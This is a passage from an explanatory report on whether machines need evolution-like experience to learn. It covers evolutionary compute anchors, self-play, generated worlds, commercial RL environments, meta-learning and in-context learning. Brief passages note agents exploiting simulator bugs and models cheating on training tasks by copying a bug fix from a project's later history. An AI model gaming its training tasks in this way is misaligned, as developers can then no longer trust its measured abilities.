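A few hard steps could still make Cotra's estimate too low. *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* raises the possibility that evolution has run on many planets and produced intelligence on very few. The economist Robin Hanson's model of alien civilizations, which Ahuja and Schmidt describe, has about six hard steps and one long-lasting civilization per 10^20 planets. The chance of completing six steps rises with the sixth power of the time available, so a single planet would need only about 2,000 times as long (the sixth root of 10^20) to have a good chance, and 10^41 doesn't have to be multiplied by the full 10^20. Erdil puts the correction at no more than a factor of a million, with no correction needed if the important abilities evolved in the last ten million years, after the final hard step.

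### Do machines need the same surroundings?

Gwern Branwen replied to Ngo that a lack of environments was not holding AI back. Nobody had failed at Go for lack of a program that knew the rules. Researchers had plenty of Atari games that their programs couldn't yet play, and OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, didn't get through all of its training text even once. Ngo answered that this shows researchers had enough tasks to work on, but not that those tasks would lead to general intelligence. He asked whether researchers would know what to train on if someone gave them 10,000 times as much computation and the methods of ten years later.

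Steven Byrnes pointed out that speech is useless until others can understand it, and there is no reason to evolve understanding until someone speaks. Likewise, the abilities needed in a technological society bring little benefit before one exists. Byrnes suspects this is why human intelligence took so long to appear. A model trained on human writing avoids this problem because it starts with a full language and everything people have recorded in it, so it can skip the slow beginning. Ngo accepted this and changed the original argument to reflect it.

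Ngo also agreed that GPT-3 was evidence that the environment mattered less than he had thought. Its developers had trained it only to predict text, and it picked up a surprising range of abilities. Models have since beaten the median person at unfamiliar games after training mainly on text and tasks that a program can check, which is further evidence for easy paths. But human writing is a product of our evolutionary history, which may have been very lucky. The success of language models suggests engineers don't need to repeat that history, but it doesn't show that a simulated world without human data would have produced the same abilities.

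## Can simulated worlds and self-play supply the missing experience?

In simulated worlds, agents can learn skills that nobody programmed, but most of those skills have so far been much less useful outside the worlds where they were learned. Developers have tried four substitutes for the experience that evolution drew on: competition between agents, worlds that get harder as an agent improves, simulated workplaces for language models, and abstract patterns produced by a short program.

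### Competition between learners

An opponent that learns keeps creating new problems, as rival animals do in nature. At OpenAI, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues used this to get simulated agents to use tools in a game of hide-and-seek (*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, 2019). Up to three hiders and three seekers moved around an arena with walls, boxes and two ramps, and could grab objects and lock them in place. The seekers had to stay still for the first 40% of each game while the hiders prepared. After that, the hiders gained a point at every step when they were all out of sight and lost one when a seeker could see any of them. The seekers got the opposite score, and no agent was rewarded for touching a box or a ramp.

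| When it appeared | New strategy |
|---|---|
| Early in training | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| After about 25 million games | Hiders build shelters out of boxes and lock them |
| About 75 million games later | Seekers use ramps to get into the shelters |
| About 10 million games later | Hiders lock the ramps far from the shelter |
| After 380 million games in total | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
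| Later still | Hiders lock every box before they build |

If each game took a minute, 380 million games would last over 700 years. The race also depended on variety that the designers supplied. When they varied the arena less from game to game, fewer of these strategies appeared.

To see what else the hide-and-seek agents had learned, Baker and colleagues gave them five new tasks with the same kinds of objects and the same controls. The agents did slightly better than agents starting from scratch on three of the tasks, such as locking a box and returning to the starting point. But they learned to build a shelter around a cylinder slightly more slowly than agents starting from scratch, even though the hiders had been building shelters for hundreds of millions of games. Baker and colleagues suspect that the skills were too entangled to reuse easily.

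An arms race can also cycle through the same strategies. Suppose two programs play rock-paper-scissors, and each trains only against the other's latest strategy. If one plays rock, the other learns to play paper, the first switches to scissors, and the second switches to rock. Both keep finding winning replies, but neither gets better at the game. AlphaStar's developers made this less likely by keeping a varied population of strategies in training.

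Competing agents also exploit faults in the simulator. They could ride boxes only because the simulator let them push themselves along without touching the ground. Some hiders used boxes as shields and left the arena. Unlike a trick an animal finds in real physics, which it can use for life, a trick that depends on a programmer's mistake is useless outside the program.

Baker and colleagues thought that no further strategies were probably possible in their arena. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, describe this as a general problem with competition at a fixed task. Two programs that play Go against each other will never learn to write poetry, however long they play, so to learn new kinds of skill they need a changing environment as well as a changing opponent.

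### Worlds that grow harder with the agent

POET invents obstacle courses and trains simulated two-legged walkers to cross them. A walker earns points for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls, and a course counts as solved when a walker reaches the end with at least 230 points. The program starts with flat ground and one untrained walker, then repeats these steps:

1. It picks courses on which the walker already scores at least 200 and changes them at random, for instance by widening a gap or raising a stump.
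2. It tries a walker on each new course and keeps the course only if the score is between 50 and 300, so that it is neither hopeless nor too easy. It gives priority to courses unlike the earlier ones, and drops the oldest when the list is full.
3. It trains each walker a little on its own course.
4. It tests walkers on each other's courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.

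The last step helps when a walker gets stuck. Wang and colleagues took three difficult courses that POET had invented and solved, and trained new walkers directly on each. The best scores from five attempts at each course were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. These walkers had learned to stop in front of the obstacles, because standing still avoids the penalty for falling.

The original POET program stopped finding new challenges after about 20,000 rounds because it could vary only a few kinds of obstacle. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) instead used a small evolving network to draw the ground, which in theory allows any shape. It also tested whether a course posed a new kind of challenge by checking whether it changed the ranking of the walkers, which required no knowledge of obstacles. For example, a walker that always keeps a leg raised might come last on flat ground but first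 among tall stumps. The improved program was still generating and solving new courses after 60,000 rounds, which took 12 days on 750 processor cores.

Even so, Wang and colleagues expected new obstacle courses to run out eventually. POET also produced many walkers that each tended to do well only on certain courses, as Ngo's hard paths hypothesis would predict. DeepMind's later XLand project instead trained each agent on a vast range of games.

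### Worlds made by other models

POET's programmers had to decide in advance what a course could contain, but a language model can propose any task it can describe. Google DeepMind (2025) used its Gemini model to train SIMA 2, an agent that plays 3D video games. Gemini sets tasks and scores the agent's attempts, and the next version of the agent trains on the results. SIMA 2 first learned from human demonstrations, then improved at unfamiliar games without any more human data, but the improvement was in the games it practiced.

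SIMA 2 also improved itself inside worlds generated by Genie 3, a network that turns a written description into a scene an agent can explore. Genie 3 generates each frame in response to what the agent does, and a user can change the weather or add a character as it runs. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) presents the network as a step towards an "unlimited curriculum" for agents. But its worlds stayed consistent for only a few minutes, and agents could do little in them besides move around. It also had difficulty simulating several independent agents, so it couldn't provide the social rivalry that may have mattered most in human evolution.

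Its successor came out in October 2026, and *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) lists sound, more advanced physics and natural human motion among its features. Agents should learn more transferable skills in a more realistic world, but they could still come to rely on the simulator's mistakes, as the seekers did when they rode their boxes.

Researchers have better measurements for simulated software. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a language model that simulates seven kinds of environment, including web browsing, a phone and a command line. Developers can choose what goes wrong in the simulation, including rare problems. Agents that trained on these problems did better than agents that trained only in real environments because of this control.

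Matching environments to the learner seems to matter more than generating many of them. The system in *EnvHarness* (2026) designs each batch of environments around what the agent can't yet do, much as POET adjusts its courses to the learner. To compare sources of environments, the researchers had an agent extract 15 reusable skills from 300 environments and then try to fix bugs in real software. The agent scored 52.1 with environments from existing benchmarks, 50.4 with generated ones not matched to its abilities, and higher than either with the targeted ones.

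### Imitation workplaces for language models

Most of the money goes into environments that imitate office work. A typical one is a copy of a program or website, with tasks and a way to score them. In a copy of Airbnb, for example, a model might have to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates. SemiAnalysis counts more than 35 companies that sell such environments, and reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds of imitation websites.

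Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in this business for Epoch AI in early 2026. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, and a few complex programming tasks cost $20,000. A copy of a simple website costs about $20,000, while a good copy of a complicated product such as Slack can cost $300,000. Buyers pay four to five times as much for exclusive access.

The computation for training can cost more than the task itself. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes that a model makes 64 attempts at a task, with 500,000 tokens per attempt at $15 per million tokens. That comes to

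64 × 0.5 × $15 = $480

and using the task in five training runs brings the total to $2,400. Mechanize sells tasks and has an interest in persuading developers to buy expensive ones, but the assumptions are plausible.

Estimates of Anthropic's total spending on environments differ. According to Barber and Denain, The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on them in the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* puts Anthropic's 2025 spending at only tens of millions of dollars and expects it to grow three- to fivefold in 2026, to less than $500 million. A billion dollars would buy 500,000 tasks at $2,000 each, yet it is small next to OpenAI's projected $19 billion for research computing in 2026, so money isn't the main limit on the number of environments.

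Making them good enough is harder. A model learns nothing from a task if it always fails or always succeeds, because it has no better and worse attempts to compare. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees want a model to succeed at least 2% or 3% of the time at first, and one suggested dropping a task once the rate reaches about 70%. POET filters tasks in the same way, but here people have to write the tasks and stop models from cheating. A model that is supposed to fix a bug may copy the repair from the project's later history. Many of the imitation websites are so full of bugs that one researcher called them useless.

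### Does practice in one workplace help in another?

Reinforcement learning in one environment helps very little in others, at least for small models. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters in one of five environments and tested them in all five. The environments were online shopping, answering questions with a search engine, crafting items in a text version of Minecraft, household chores, and moving around a grid.

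| Model | Average gain where it trained | Average gain in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 51 points | 3.3 points |
| 7 billion parameters | 41 points | 3.4 points |

Some individual effects were large, which the averages don't show. Practice with the search engine raised the larger model's shopping score from 29 to 47, perhaps because both tasks draw on general knowledge. Practice on the grid lowered its shopping score to 10.

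Learning carried over very well between tasks in the same environment. When the larger model practiced only easy shopping tasks, its score on hard ones rose from 17 to 78. It had evidently learned how the shop worked, which helped with any purchase but not with chores. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) therefore argues that developers should distinguish between adding more tasks under the same rules and adding worlds with new rules. Training on many more shopping tasks might greatly improve a model's shopping without helping it do much else.

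Training in several environments looks more promising. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), one copy of a model practiced on 25,000 real problems from programming contests, and another on 20,000 synthetic problems across four environments. The second copy improved more at mathematics, which neither had practiced. The two problem sets also differed in other ways, so the variety of environments may not be the only cause.

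*EnvScaler* (2026) used programs to generate environments in which a model has to combine several software tools. Training on examples from these environments raised scores on three outside tests by an average of 8.7, 4.3 and 11.6 points, and reinforcement learning raised them further. All three tests also involve using tools, so the results show that the skills carry over to similar work, but not that they would help with something like graphic design.

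Even the harness can limit transfer between environments. Xi and colleagues found that transfer depended partly on whether two environments presented information and accepted commands in similar ways. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that developers often vary the tasks and environments but not the harness, and proposes varying all three.

These experiments used far smaller models and fewer environments than leading developers use. GPT-6 Astra may have learned unfamiliar games so quickly partly because it had practiced in a huge variety of environments. But it also had better pretraining than the models in these studies, and only OpenAI could measure how much each contributed.

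### Learning from patterns with no meaning

A network can also benefit from data that has nothing to do with people, animals or the physical world. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) trained language models on patterns generated by cellular automata before training them on text. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change at once, each according to the cells around it. The grids were 12 by 12, and each cell had one of ten states. Each sequence of grids followed a new rule, set by a tiny network with random weights. The language model saw successive grids and had to predict what came next.

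Every sequence had its own rule, so memorizing earlier sequences helped little. The model had to work out the rule from the grids it had already seen in that sequence, which is a form of in-context learning.

After 164 million tokens of automata data, the models were trained on ordinary text. A 3-billion-parameter model ended with 6% lower perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, than the same model without the automata. It also matched that model's final perplexity with 1.6 times less data. In a separate comparison, the automata helped more than a warm-up on 1.6 billion tokens of text. The gains on reasoning tests were less consistent. With 32 tries at each school mathematics problem, the share solved rose only from 36.6% to 37.9%, and a small gain in programming could have been chance.

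To find out where the benefit came from, Lee and colleagues reset selected parts of the network to random weights before the language training. Resetting the attention layers, which let a network use earlier tokens when it predicts the next one, hurt performance the most. For web text, resetting some of the other layers helped, presumably because they had learned details of the automata that interfered with learning the text.

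The trained networks also had 22 times as many attention units that search for earlier matches to the current pattern as networks with random weights. These units are part of the machinery for in-context learning. In earlier work that Charpentier and colleagues cite, that machinery formed only after at least 2.5 billion tokens of text. Training on the automata produced some of this machinery with fewer tokens than the number of words a person encounters by adulthood. This fits the idea that evolution mainly improved how people learn, since a short program generated all the data, much as genes generate the waves in an unborn animal's retina.

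But a 1.6-fold saving is tiny compared with the gap between people and machines, which is at least 50,000-fold for language. The benefit kept growing with more automata data when each cell had two states, but it peaked at a moderate amount of data when cells had ten or more. The best complexity for the patterns also depended on the later training data, with simpler patterns working better for code than for web text. The largest run used 98 billion tokens, so nobody knows whether the method would help a model trained on trillions.

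### How good are the substitutes?

| Substitute | Diversity | Pressure from opponents | Faithfulness to the real world | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Limited by the game | Strong | Only as good as the simulator | Hundreds of millions of games |
| Worlds that adjust to the agent | Potentially very high | Usually none, though tasks get harder | Poor in POET, much better in Genie | Mostly computation |
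| Imitation workplaces | Wide for office work | Usually none | Good for software, poor for colleagues and physical work | $200 to $2,000 for most tasks, plus computation |
| Cellular automata | Endless rules of one kind | None | None | Very low |

Evolution combined a rich world with opponents that learn, and none of these substitutes provides both well. Developers could put rival agents into generated worlds, or give a model doing office work a competitor that keeps changing its plans. This is worth testing, but the results so far give little reason to think opponents are essential. Agents trained on hide-and-seek faced the strongest competition but gained only slightly on new tasks in the same arena, while training on automata, which involved no opponents, improved a network's ability to learn from text.

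Imitation workplaces are the best choice for training a model to do a particular office job, because the practice closely resembles the work. For learning unfamiliar work, the most promising approach is probably to generate environments with different rules and match them to what the model can't yet do. Each new environment has to teach the model something about how to learn, or it will just collect separate skills, as POET's walkers did.

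## How does a system learn to learn, and what limits it?

A system learns to learn by training briefly on many tasks, until it can learn a new one from very little data. Researchers call this meta-learning. It speeds up learning mainly on tasks related to the ones the system trained on.

Those tasks come from a task distribution, meaning the range of training tasks together with how often each occurs. In every round, the outer loop draws a task at random and the inner loop learns it from a small amount of data. The outer loop then measures how well that went, and adjusts the learner to do better on such tasks in future. Formally, it looks for the learner that minimizes

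Σ *P*(task) × (average loss on that task)

where *P*(task) is how often the task comes up, and the loss measures the learner's errors during or after its brief practice.

### Learning in the weights and learning in memory

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced a method called MAML, which searches for good starting weights. Its inner loop is ordinary training, in which a small step changes the weights *w* to *w* − *a*∇*L*(*w*). Here *L* is the loss on the task, ∇*L*(*w*) is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and *a* is the step size. The outer loop chooses the *w* that minimizes

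Σ *L*(*w* − *a*∇*L*(*w*))

summed over the training tasks. MAML therefore judges the starting weights by how well the network does after the step.

MAML can choose a very different starting point from ordinary training. Suppose a network has one weight and two tasks, with losses of *w*²/2 and 9(*w* − 10)²/2. The ideal weights are 0 and 10, respectively. Ordinary training minimizes the total loss and gives *w* = 9, because the second task's squared error counts nine times as much. But with a step size of 0.1, one step on the second task covers nine-tenths of the distance to its ideal weight, while one step on the first covers only a tenth. MAML therefore starts at *w* = 1, close to the ideal weight for the task that is slow to learn. After one separate step on each task, the total loss is about 4, compared with 33 for a network that started at 9.

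RL² (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) learns a new task without changing its network's weights. The network has a memory and plays several rounds in one unfamiliar environment. The memory lasts from round to round, but the researchers clear it before the network moves to a new environment. During training, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm slowly adjusts the weights to increase the total reward over all the rounds. The weights come to hold a method of learning, while the memory holds what the network has found out about the current environment. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that exploration needs no separate reward, because finding things out early brings more reward later.

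Duan and colleagues tested this on slot machines with unknown odds. With five machines and ten pulls, the network won 6.7 times on average, compared with 5.0 for random play and 6.6 for the Gittins index, a method mathematicians designed for such problems. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, the network won 439 times and the Gittins index 464. The same network matched the Gittins index when the researchers trained it to copy that method's choices. It could therefore have used a better strategy on the harder problem, but the outer loop had failed to find one.

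### Why the learner comes to approximate Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference means giving every possible explanation a probability and revising those probabilities as evidence comes in. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains why a network with a memory ends up doing something very similar without being programmed to.

The simplest case is a network that predicts coin tosses. In each round, the trainer picks a coin at random and tosses it several times, and the network gives the probability of heads before each toss. The network starts each round with a blank memory, and the trainer never tells it the coin's chance of heads. If the network gave probability *p* to the result that occurs, its loss is −log *p*. To minimize this loss over many rounds, the probability it gives must match how often heads follows the tosses it has seen so far in the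 round.

Suppose every bias from 0 to 1 is equally common among the training coins. A quarter of all sequences then begin with three heads, and a fifth begin with four. After three heads, the next toss is therefore heads in (1/5) ÷ (1/4) = 80% of cases, so a well-trained network predicts 0.80. In general, it predicts

(heads so far + 1) ÷ (tosses so far + 2)

which is also what Bayes' rule gives if every bias is equally likely at first. The network doesn't have to calculate the probability of each bias, because the training sequences already occur in the right proportions.

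If the training coins have only two biases, 0.5 and 0.9, the network learns a different prior. The chance of three heads in a row is 0.5³ = 0.125 for the first coin and 0.9³ = 0.729 for the second. After three heads, the probability that the coin is the second one is 0.729 ÷ (0.125 + 0.729), or 85%, and the predicted chance of heads on the next flip is 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.5 ≈ 0.84.

| Tosses so far | Prediction after training on every bias | Prediction after training on 0.5 and 0.9 only |
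|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Three heads | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Ten tails | 0.08 | 0.50 |

The narrow training helps if the new coin has a bias of 0.9, since the prediction gets close to 0.9 sooner. But an ideal predictor with this training can never go below 0.5, even for a coin that nearly always lands tails, because it assigns such coins zero probability and no number of tosses will change that.

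Ortega and colleagues trained a small network on 100,000 sequences of ten coin tosses. Its memory came to work much like a count of heads and tails, so heads then tails left it in nearly the same state as tails then heads. Training used a million tosses in total and produced a network that could learn a lot from three. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues found that trained and ideal learners behaved alike on several prediction and gambling tasks. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) reports similar results for transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, though a gap between trained and ideal learners remains and depends on the number and length of the training sequences.

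A prompt can't always prepare a network for a new task, even if the network's training included every coin in that task. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025) took a network trained on coins of every bias and looked for a prompt that would prepare it for coins with a bias of either 0.2 or 0.8. They found none that worked perfectly, because tosses that make one bias more likely make the other less likely. Training the weights further could solve the problem. The researchers expect prompts to fail similarly when a task needs behavior unlike anything in the training data, though they admit it is hard to say which tasks are that new to a large language model.

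### How pretraining produces the same ability by accident

Language models learn from examples in their input even though their pretraining only teaches them to predict text. This makes sense if each document is seen as a new task. The topic, the author's style and the names of the characters are unknown at the start but stay much the same throughout, so a model that works them out from the first page will predict the second page better. Genewein and colleagues therefore describe leading models as implicitly meta-trained.

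Large language models seem to learn about coins in a roughly Bayesian way. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) reports that they often started with a wrong estimate of a coin's bias and tended to ignore the correct value when told it, but revised their predictions sensibly as they saw tosses. *BayesBench* (2026) found larger errors. Smaller models often predicted probabilities too close to 0.5, while larger ones frequently became too certain. Internet text probably contains few long records of coin tosses, so this may be a harsh test of how well the models learn from ordinary writing.

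In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) investigated which features of the training data matter for in-context learning. Their transformer saw eight handwritten characters with labels and then had to label a ninth. Each character normally kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorize the labels. The test used new characters with random labels, so the network could label the ninth correctly only by using the eight examples.

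In-context learning appeared when the data were "bursty", meaning that the ninth character often appeared several times among the eight before it, and when there were many different characters. It improved as the number of different characters rose from 100 to 1,600 and then to 12,800, and also when one character could have several labels or when drawings of the same character varied more. Most of these changes make memorizing harder. Ordinary text has similar features. For example, an unusual surname may appear many times in one news story and hardly ever anywhere else.

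The networks that learned best from their input usually remembered less from training. Networks could do both when a few characters were very common and most were rare, as with words in a language. Recurrent networks, which pass a fixed-size memory from step to step, didn't develop in-context learning from these data. Yet they worked in RL² and the coin predictor, probably because memorizing couldn't solve those training tasks.

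Later work looked at real text. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, studied the attention units that search for earlier matches to the current pattern. If A came before B earlier in the text, such a unit predicts B when A appears again. These units formed only if pairs of tokens repeated often enough, and if the first token of a pair reliably predicted the second. The amount of training text needed was roughly

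574,000 × *B*^0.63 × *C*^0.38 tokens

where *B* is the number of text passages the model processes before each change to its weights, and *C* is the length of each passage in tokens. The size of the model made no significant difference.

The formula gives about 46 million tokens with 16 passages of 1,024 tokens, and about 820 million with 1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens. So the 2.5 to 5 billion tokens that earlier work found for the machinery of in-context learning is not a fixed requirement. At least the part that finds matches can form with less text than the 200 million words a person encounters by adulthood. But learning a task takes more than finding a match. *Contrast Matters* (2026) reports that models need contrasting examples within the same input, or they may copy labels from it.

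Human text isn't essential either. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026), a model trained by self-play without human data learned to do six tasks from examples. Models trained on fixed collections of synthetic data mostly did much worse.

### How many tasks are enough?

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) measured how many tasks a transformer must practice before it can learn new ones. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers. Each example had eight inputs and a total, which was calculated by multiplying each input by the matching hidden number, adding up the results, and then adding random noise. After up to 16 examples, the transformer had to predict the total for the next eight inputs.

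With up to about 64 lists in training, the transformer behaved like a Bayesian predictor that considered only those lists, and it did badly on new ones. The effect of further training on the same lists changed somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 lists. With fewer lists, further training generally made the transformer worse at new ones, because it relied more on memorized answers. With more lists, further training made it better, and it did about as well on new lists as ridge regression, the best possible method for this problem when any list can occur.

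A strictly Bayesian predictor with the same training could not have done this, because it would have given every new list a probability of zero. The coin predictor's limit of 0.5 also applies only to an ideal predictor. A real network may handle unfamiliar tasks better because it hasn't fitted its training tasks perfectly.

The number of lists needed rose slowly as the tasks became more complicated. It roughly doubled when the lists grew from 8 numbers to 16, and again when they grew to 32. The signs of the hidden numbers alone can be chosen in 256 ways for lists of 8 and over 4 billion ways for lists of 32, so the transformer evidently didn't need examples from every part of the range.

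*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains the turning point as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. Memorizing the training tasks gives the lowest loss on those tasks, but a general method is simpler when there are many of them. Networks trained on an intermediate number of tasks often learned the general method first, then lost it as training continued. The time before they lost it grew more than proportionally with the number of tasks. Training a model for too long on too few tasks could therefore make it less adaptable.

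The range of tasks matters as well as their number. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) defined each task by a hidden list of ten numbers, which one can picture as a direction in ten-dimensional space. They trained transformers only on tasks whose directions were within a certain angle of a fixed one. If the angle was below about 120°, the transformers learned new tasks well only inside that range. Above 120°, they learned tasks in all directions about equally well, even those nearly opposite to the fixed one.

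This required a very broad training range, though. In ten dimensions, about 94% of all directions lie within 120° of any given one. Training on the half within 90° wasn't enough for good results everywhere, although even much narrower training helped somewhat outside its range.

### The price of learning quickly

The slot machines, coins and hidden lists all show that a system must first train on a broad range of tasks before it can learn new ones quickly. But a learner with broader training considers more possibilities, so it needs more evidence to choose between them. Goddard and colleagues found that transformers with narrow training beat a standard general-purpose method on tasks within their training range when they had only a few examples. A developer who knows what a model will have to do may therefore prefer narrow training.

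More varied training doesn't always help a system learn a new kind of task. *Meta-learning to Address Data Shift in Time Series Classification* (2026) found that how closely the training tasks resembled the test tasks mattered more than how varied they were. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) studied agents that moved through a series of task distributions. Variety helped them transfer what they had learned to other distributions, but a lot of variety made later distributions harder to learn. Training on a very wide range of tasks at the start may therefore prepare a system poorly for a job that keeps changing.

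### Can a finite range of tasks cover an unlimited one?

Tasks often share parts, so machines may need practice on only some of what people do, even if people learn quickly because their prior covers so much. Someone who can read a table and write a formula can combine the two in a spreadsheet they have never seen.

Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, calculated how much training this can save. If a task has *T* steps, with *D* possible operations at each step, there are *D*^*T* possible tasks. Each training task demonstrates one operation at every step. A learner that can identify the operations separately needs to see each one only once per step, which takes roughly *D* × ln *D* random tasks because some operations repeat before all have appeared. Adding steps therefore greatly increases the number of possible tasks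 but requires hardly any extra training.

They tested this with rows of 15 zeros and ones. Each task had a secret set of seven positions, and the transformer had to say whether the number of ones in those positions was odd. There are 6,435 such sets. After training on 122 of them, the transformer was over 95% accurate on the others.

The transformer succeeded only when the examples included the running answer after each secret position. Without these intermediate steps, its accuracy stayed close to chance no matter how many tasks it was trained on. The researchers had in effect shown it how to divide each task into parts, which a new employee or someone playing an unfamiliar game usually has to work out.

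Two further tests, with ten positions and three secret ones, show the limits of this reuse. When positions 4 and 6 never occurred together in training, the transformer still got 96.2% of answers right on tasks that combined them. When position 5 was never the second secret position in training, accuracy on tasks where it was fell to 45.6%, no better than guessing, even though the transformer had seen position 5 used first and third. So a part that a person would consider familiar can be completely new to a network.

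Recombining familiar parts can also be difficult. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports that the accuracy of image-recognition networks dropped by 27% to 95% on combinations they hadn't seen. Adding more pictures of the same combinations didn't fix this, but a greater variety of combinations helped. Variety can also speed up training. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) suggests this is because a network first learns what its tasks have in common, and then learns the differences much faster.

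Evolution's experience may be easier to replace than its size suggests, because most of it repeated the same reusable parts. The number of different parts may matter more than the total amount of experience.

For most real work, nobody has a list of the operations that make up the tasks. Ortega and colleagues wrote in 2019 that they knew of no adequate formal language for describing how tasks are structured, or for judging whether two sets of tasks are similar. Abedsoltan and colleagues could calculate how much training was enough because they built their tasks from known operations. A developer training a model for office work has to guess, and may not learn that the training missed something until the model fails.

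## How far have systems trained to adapt got?

In 2023, an agent that had practiced a huge range of simulated tasks learned new ones within minutes, about as quickly as people did. Researchers have since trained systems to learn invented grammars, colored-grid puzzles and unfamiliar games. Most of these systems do well only on new tasks that resemble the ones they practiced, and few keep what they learn once the task ends.

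### AdA learns at human speed

DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team trained its agent, AdA, in a simulated 3D world called XLand (*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, 2023). Each XLand task combines a world, a game and sometimes other players. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) introduced this design, with games ranging from fully competitive to fully cooperative.

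AdA's version of XLand also has rules about how objects react. For example, when a yellow sphere and a black cube come close together, a purple cube might replace them. The game can hide these rules, so a player may have to discover them by bringing objects together. There are more than 10^40 possible tasks.

Like RL², AdA learns a new task using its memory, without changing its weights. In training, it played each task up to six times in a row, for 10 to 40 seconds at a time. The network had 353 million weights and trained for 100 billion steps, which is more than 400 years of play at AdA's rate of 7.5 steps a second.

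The team prepared 25 billion training tasks by pairing 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games. Most random tasks would have been too easy or too hard to teach AdA anything, so a program chose which ones to use. It kept an archive of tasks on which AdA seemed to fall furthest short of the best possible score, judged by its last attempt. The program occasionally tried a new task, which replaced the least useful one in the archive if AdA had more room to improve on it. AdA learned much better this way than from random tasks. The archive gradually filled with more complicated tasks, although the program wasn't designed to favor them.

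AdA scored higher with more attempts on over 80% of 1,000 new tasks from the same generator. The team also designed 30 tasks by hand and gave them to both AdA and people. On most of these, AdA improved from one attempt to the next at least as quickly as people did. In a task where combining the wrong pair of objects leads to a dead end, AdA tried different combinations until it found the right one, then carried out the solution faster on later attempts. After eight attempts, AdA did nearly as well as a version whose weights had been trained further on the test tasks.

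The comparison is better evidence of how quickly AdA and the people improved than of which played better. The human players had practiced in XLand beforehand, and some complained of lag. The scores were also relative to what AdA could achieve with further training, which isn't a natural standard for people.

People could solve a few of the tasks that AdA couldn't. One was Spacer Tool, in which the player has to use one object to move another. This is extremely rare in XLand, so AdA had hardly ever practiced anything like it. AdA could also solve some tasks that people couldn't, probably because the controls were difficult.

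Agents trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks did better than agents of the same size trained on 200 million, and the larger network gained more from the extra variety. But training on 25 billion tasks still didn't teach AdA to use an object as a tool, which suggests that the kinds of problem in the pool matter, not just the number of tasks.

### Combining new words

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) gave people and a small network the same nonsense language to learn. Each instruction stood for a row of colored circles. In one version, "dax" meant a red circle and "fep" meant showing the previous word's circle three times, so "dax fep" meant three red circles. "Kiki" swapped the order of whatever came before and after it. After 14 examples, the learner had to work out ten new instructions, some combining several of these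 words.

The network had about 1.4 million weights. It trained on 100,000 small languages, each with its own randomly generated rules, so memorizing a word's meaning in one language did not help with the next.

| Measure | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| New instructions correct | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct when the answer was longer than any in the examples | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Share of errors that turned each word into one circle | 24.4% | 56.3% |

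The match in the first row is close partly because Lake and Baroni replaced some of the correct answers in training with typical human mistakes, at about the rate people made them. In the best of ten training runs, the network got every instruction right when it gave its most probable answer instead of picking one at random according to its probabilities.

They also tried the method on two standard tests, one translating commands into actions and the other translating sentences into logical formulas. The first gave the network a single example of the command "jump" and then used it in longer commands such as "jump around right twice and walk thrice". An ordinary network with the same design got 99.27% of these wrong, and the specially trained one got 0.22%. But the specially trained network got every answer wrong when the output had to be longer than in training. It also failed completely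 on three kinds of new, more complicated sentence structure.

This is consistent with the second row of the table because the network in the colored-circle experiment had practiced on thousands of languages that called for the same kind of extension. Lake and Baroni conclude that meta-learning works when the new task as a whole falls within the range of the training tasks, even if an individual question looks unlike the examples given with it. Practice at reusing words doesn't teach a network to handle longer sentences unless the training also rewards that.

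The people spent an average of 23 minutes on the experiment and had not practiced on 100,000 artificial languages beforehand. But they had used at least one real language all their lives, and Lake and Baroni point out that children also get better at learning words as they grow up.

### A discovered learning rule

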